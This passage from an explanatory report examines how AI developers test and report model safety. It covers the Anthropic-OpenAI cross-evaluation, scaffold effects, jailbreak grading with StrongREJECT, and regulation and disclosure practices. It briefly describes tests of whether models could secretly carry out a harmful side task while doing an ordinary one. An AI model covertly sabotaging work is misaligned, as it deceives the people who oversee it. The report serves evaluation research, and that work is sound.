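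Anthropic had the opposite problem because its scaffold suited Claude. The scaffold passed tool requests as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism, and it discarded the models' private reasoning between turns. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attribute almost entirely to this setup. They also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their software.

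Such a handicap can make a model look worse or better. The good results for o3 on misuse are fairly convincing because they came from a competitor's test in an unfamiliar setting. But Anthropic also tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an ordinary one. The Claude models succeeded far more often, which made them look more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the scaffold, which made OpenAI's models less competent at everything, including sabotage.

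The jailbreak result shows how much a score can depend on the grader. OpenAI used its own version of StrongREJECT, with 60 questions chosen to fit its policies and about 20 variations of each. It reported the average score on the most harmful tenth of attempts. When its researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. The automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged answers that steered the user towards something harmless.

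Scoring only the worst tenth of attempts magnifies grader mistakes. Suppose a model handles all of 1,000 attempts safely, but the grader wrongly marks 50 of them as complete failures. The model scores 0.95 out of 1 over all 1,000 attempts, but only 0.50 over the worst 100, which include all 50 mistakes. StrongREJECT is the only safety benchmark that Stanford HAI found in GPT-5.2's published results. A rival developer using the original question set would be reporting a different test under the same name.

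The exchange was most useful for finding faults in tests that each company had previously run mostly on its own models. It also partly solved the problem of selective reporting, because neither company controlled which tests the other would run on its models, although each still chose which of its own tests to use. The exchange probably did not cause the improvements that both companies mention in their later models. GPT-5, for instance, came out in early August, only weeks after the testing, so most of the work on it must already have been finished when the tests were run.

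Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. Bowman's team preferred to release test materials that anyone can use, and Anthropic published several of its own. OpenAI wanted more standard scaffolding and thought government institutes were particularly well placed to help.

### Voluntary standards and legal duties

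Developers have had good advice about reporting for years, long enough for it to affect their reports. Researchers proposed model cards, a standard summary of a model and its tests, in 2019, and many developers publish something similar. Yet when Türkoğlu scored the 40 technical reports on five practices, including re-running rival models and reporting more than one training run, 24 reports met none and no report met more than three. None of the 26 reports from 2024 or later mentioned a second training run. The scoring was strict, and a second full training run can be prohibitively expensive, but developers who trained a model only once could easily say so.

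Reuel and colleagues attribute the low uptake of earlier forms partly to the work of filling them in, so their approach is to collect the information automatically. They are integrating Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face and have been talking to the American and British government institutes. This could make gaps more visible without any effort from developers. It is unknown whether developers will then fill the gaps, but they will have more reason to if customers start asking about them.

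There is some evidence that customers might. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of business respondents named the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their AI practices, and 33% named NIST's voluntary risk framework. Both appeared on the list for the first time that year. But these documents cover how an organisation manages AI, and a company can follow them without asking its supplier for a comparable attack success rate.

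So far, the law has required testing more than comparable results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and to document the results for regulators. It doesn't list benchmarks that every developer must report, and most of the documentation goes to regulators rather than buyers, so two companies could comply without giving the public comparable scores.

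A stronger reporting requirement could follow the rule of "report or explain". A regulator or standards body would name a few tests, fix the number of attempts and the grading method, and require each developer to publish its result or state why it hadn't. This would make clear why a result was missing. It would also give developers a reason to concentrate on the named tests, at the risk of neglecting other work, so the list would have to be short and someone would have to replace tests as they became less useful.

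### Good and bad reasons for private tests

Developers have sensible reasons for preferring their own tests. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Academic researchers were mostly content with public benchmarks. People working on products and policy often weren't, because the questions had little to do with what their users did. One interviewee who worked on medical AI had found that good results on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to the clinic.

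For safety, another reason was that public tests could fail to fit a company's own policy. A research scientist who built one company's safety tests said its "policy is specific to our company". A children's homework assistant and a tool for security researchers should refuse different things, but a shared test has to apply one standard. OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it selected StrongREJECT questions to match its own rules.

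The interviews also give mixed evidence on how much scores influence companies. A software developer told Hardy and colleagues that he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. Others had seen companies halt a project or send engineers back to find a mistake because of a bad score. Scores seem more useful to these companies for detecting problems than as targets, though 19 interviews from 2024 can't show how common that is.

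Contamination and security are also good reasons for secrecy. A public collection of working attacks would help attackers, and Bowman and colleagues themselves removed the details from conversations in which models had described how to make weapons and drugs.

But contamination and security are reasons to hide only the test items. A neutral body can hold the items, as NIST once did for speech recognition and Gray Swan does now, and publish every developer's score. Developers can also disclose the number of attempts and the grading rule, since neither would help an attacker much. As the argument from fit shows, a shared test may miss what matters most in a particular product, but that is a reason to run a private test as well as the shared one. If North's customers mostly handle invoices, North should test against attacks hidden in invoices, and it can still publish its result on the university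 group's 500 tasks.
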